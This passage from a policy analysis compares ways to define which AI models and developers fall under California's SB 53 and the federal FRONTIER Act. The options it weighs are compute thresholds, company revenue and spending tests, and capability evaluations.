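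| $50 million in revenue, $400 million spent on AI | 1.2 × 10^26 ($228 million) | Lighter duties | No duties |
| $2 billion in revenue from AI | 6 × 10^25 ($114 million) | No duties | Full duties |
| No revenue, $1.2 billion spent on AI research | 6 × 10^25 ($114 million) | No duties | Full duties |
| $40 billion from selling cars, $400 million spent on AI | 1.2 × 10^26 ($228 million) | Full duties | No duties |

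Sacks's objection does not apply to the proposal as Anthropic wrote it. The small company in the first row would have no duties, and the one in the second row would be better off than it is under SB 53. The company in the fourth row might be much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but it spends $1.2 billion a year on research, so it can afford to test its models.

The objection would have more force if lawmakers adopted the 10^25 threshold without the condition on size. If California replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in SB 53, any company that spent about $19 million on computing for a general-purpose model could become a frontier developer. SB 53's duties for smaller developers are light, but Anthropic's framework has heavier ones, including regular independent evaluation and a risk report at least every six months. Imposing those on a company with 30 employees would have roughly the effect Sacks fears.

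His comparison with leading models also looks doubtful. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models would exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and some would be among the most capable models in the world. If leading models all used about 10^27 operations, there would be less reason to lower the threshold, since a threshold of 10^26 would still cover them.

### Regulating the company

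Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a bigger change in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under their "entity-based" approach, the law would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI and identify them by features of the business instead of the model.

Much of the risk depends on the company. Its security determines whether someone can steal the weights, and its managers decide how to use a model internally and how much computing to give it for each answer. The training total measures none of this. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and trains 20 models with 4 × 10^25 operations each. SB 53 covers none of them. A law that applied to every company with that much AI spending would cover this one. It would also avoid most of the counting problems in SB 53, because nobody would need to decide whether the attempts a model writes in reinforcement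 learning count as training, or how much of last year's run counts toward this year's model.

Anthropic considered cutoffs based on a company's revenue or spending before it proposed 10^25. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave as examples about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and asked start-ups for their views.

The FRONTIER Act's July text combines the two approaches. A company must first have trained a model above 10^26, or started to. Its duties then depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

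| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The House of Representatives text counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill, but its revenue is far too low for SB 53's heavier duties. A start-up with no revenue would not qualify as a large developer under the bill, however much it spent, because it must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

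Newsom's experts had objected that a test based on the developer can miss a small company with a risky model and catch a huge one that is only experimenting with AI. Measuring AI spending instead of total revenue would mostly avoid catching the huge company, but it could still miss the small one, and cheaper training makes that problem worse. Spending is also easier to dispute than a count of operations, because a cloud company would have to decide how much of a data center, or of an engineer's salary, to attribute to AI development.

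Ball later served on the advisory group for the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, and has since joined OpenAI. The report counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures the danger more directly. Evaluators might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it can break into a realistic computer network on its own. Such tests could identify a dangerous distilled model that took one percent as much computing to train as its teacher, or a model that became dangerous when its developer connected it to new tools. A test for chemical weapons might even have identified the drug-design system that researchers altered in 2022, although a law would also have to drop the requirement that a model be general-purpose to cover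 that system.

As Newsom's experts noted, capability tests cannot be run until a model exists. A developer can test saved copies during training, but the most dangerous abilities may appear only in the last stage. Under a law that relied on capability tests alone, a company could not know before training whether it had to protect the weights from theft.

Forecasts could help a little. Kaplan writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a company could in principle set a limit on that forecast. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and a forecast of loss would be little help in predicting whether a model will learn to attack computer networks during reinforcement learning.

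Testing everyone would also burden the small developers that lawmakers want to spare. Suppose proper tests for biological and cyber risks cost $200,000. A company that spent $190,000 on computing for a model of 10^23 operations would have to roughly double its budget to show that the law did not apply to it. A compute threshold avoids this, because the company can simply calculate that its model falls below it.

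For that reason, the existing proposals mostly use capabilities as a second step. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to define capability thresholds in their own frameworks, but these determine how a developer handles a model, not which models the law covers. Anthropic would require a new system card when a covered model is materially more capable than its developer's earlier models, or when the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards. Under that rule, a developer could release a minor update without a new card even if the update took a lot of computing.

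### How the line could move

California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to send the Legislature its first recommendations on the definitions. It has reason to reconsider "frontier model" because of Anthropic's disclosure, and "large frontier developer" because some start-ups have raised billions of dollars from investors.

SB 53 lists five factors for the department to weigh, one of which is input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The table gives a rough judgment of how the four approaches compare on the other factors.

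| Factor | 10^26 operations | 10^25 and company size | Company spending alone | Capability tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar thresholds elsewhere | July text of the FRONTIER Act | EU number, without the size condition | Part of the FRONTIER Act | No agreed test |
| Developers can tell before training | Yes, unless close to the line | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Simplicity | High, except for later training | Medium | Medium | Low |
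| Outsiders can check | Rarely | Size more easily than operations | Partly | Yes, with access to the model |

No approach does well on every factor. A compute threshold makes it easier to tell before training whether the definition will apply, while capability tests are easier for outsiders to verify. The factors also don't include how much harm a definition would miss, so the department would have to base a lower number on the law's general instruction to keep up with technology and science.

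Federal law could decide the matter instead, because the department must align its recommendations with a federal definition where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 figure by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because those advances are the best reason to lower the figure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of the bill in November, with a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

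On 18 November the Governor of California also announced recommendations for mandatory baseline safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with four outside experts, separately from the Department of Technology's review. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would make the 10^26 threshold irrelevant to them. But the announcement does not define an AI company or offer a new compute threshold, and the Legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

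The Department of Technology does not appear to have proposed a new definition yet. In August 2026, the department's entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the deadline but no filed report.

New York's DIGIT office does not appear to have proposed one either, and its yearly recommendations to the legislature do not begin until 2028. It could act sooner by using its power to add reporting requirements. For example, it might be able to ask large frontier developers for information about models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The state would then learn more about efficient models without changing the statute, but only from companies that had already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26.
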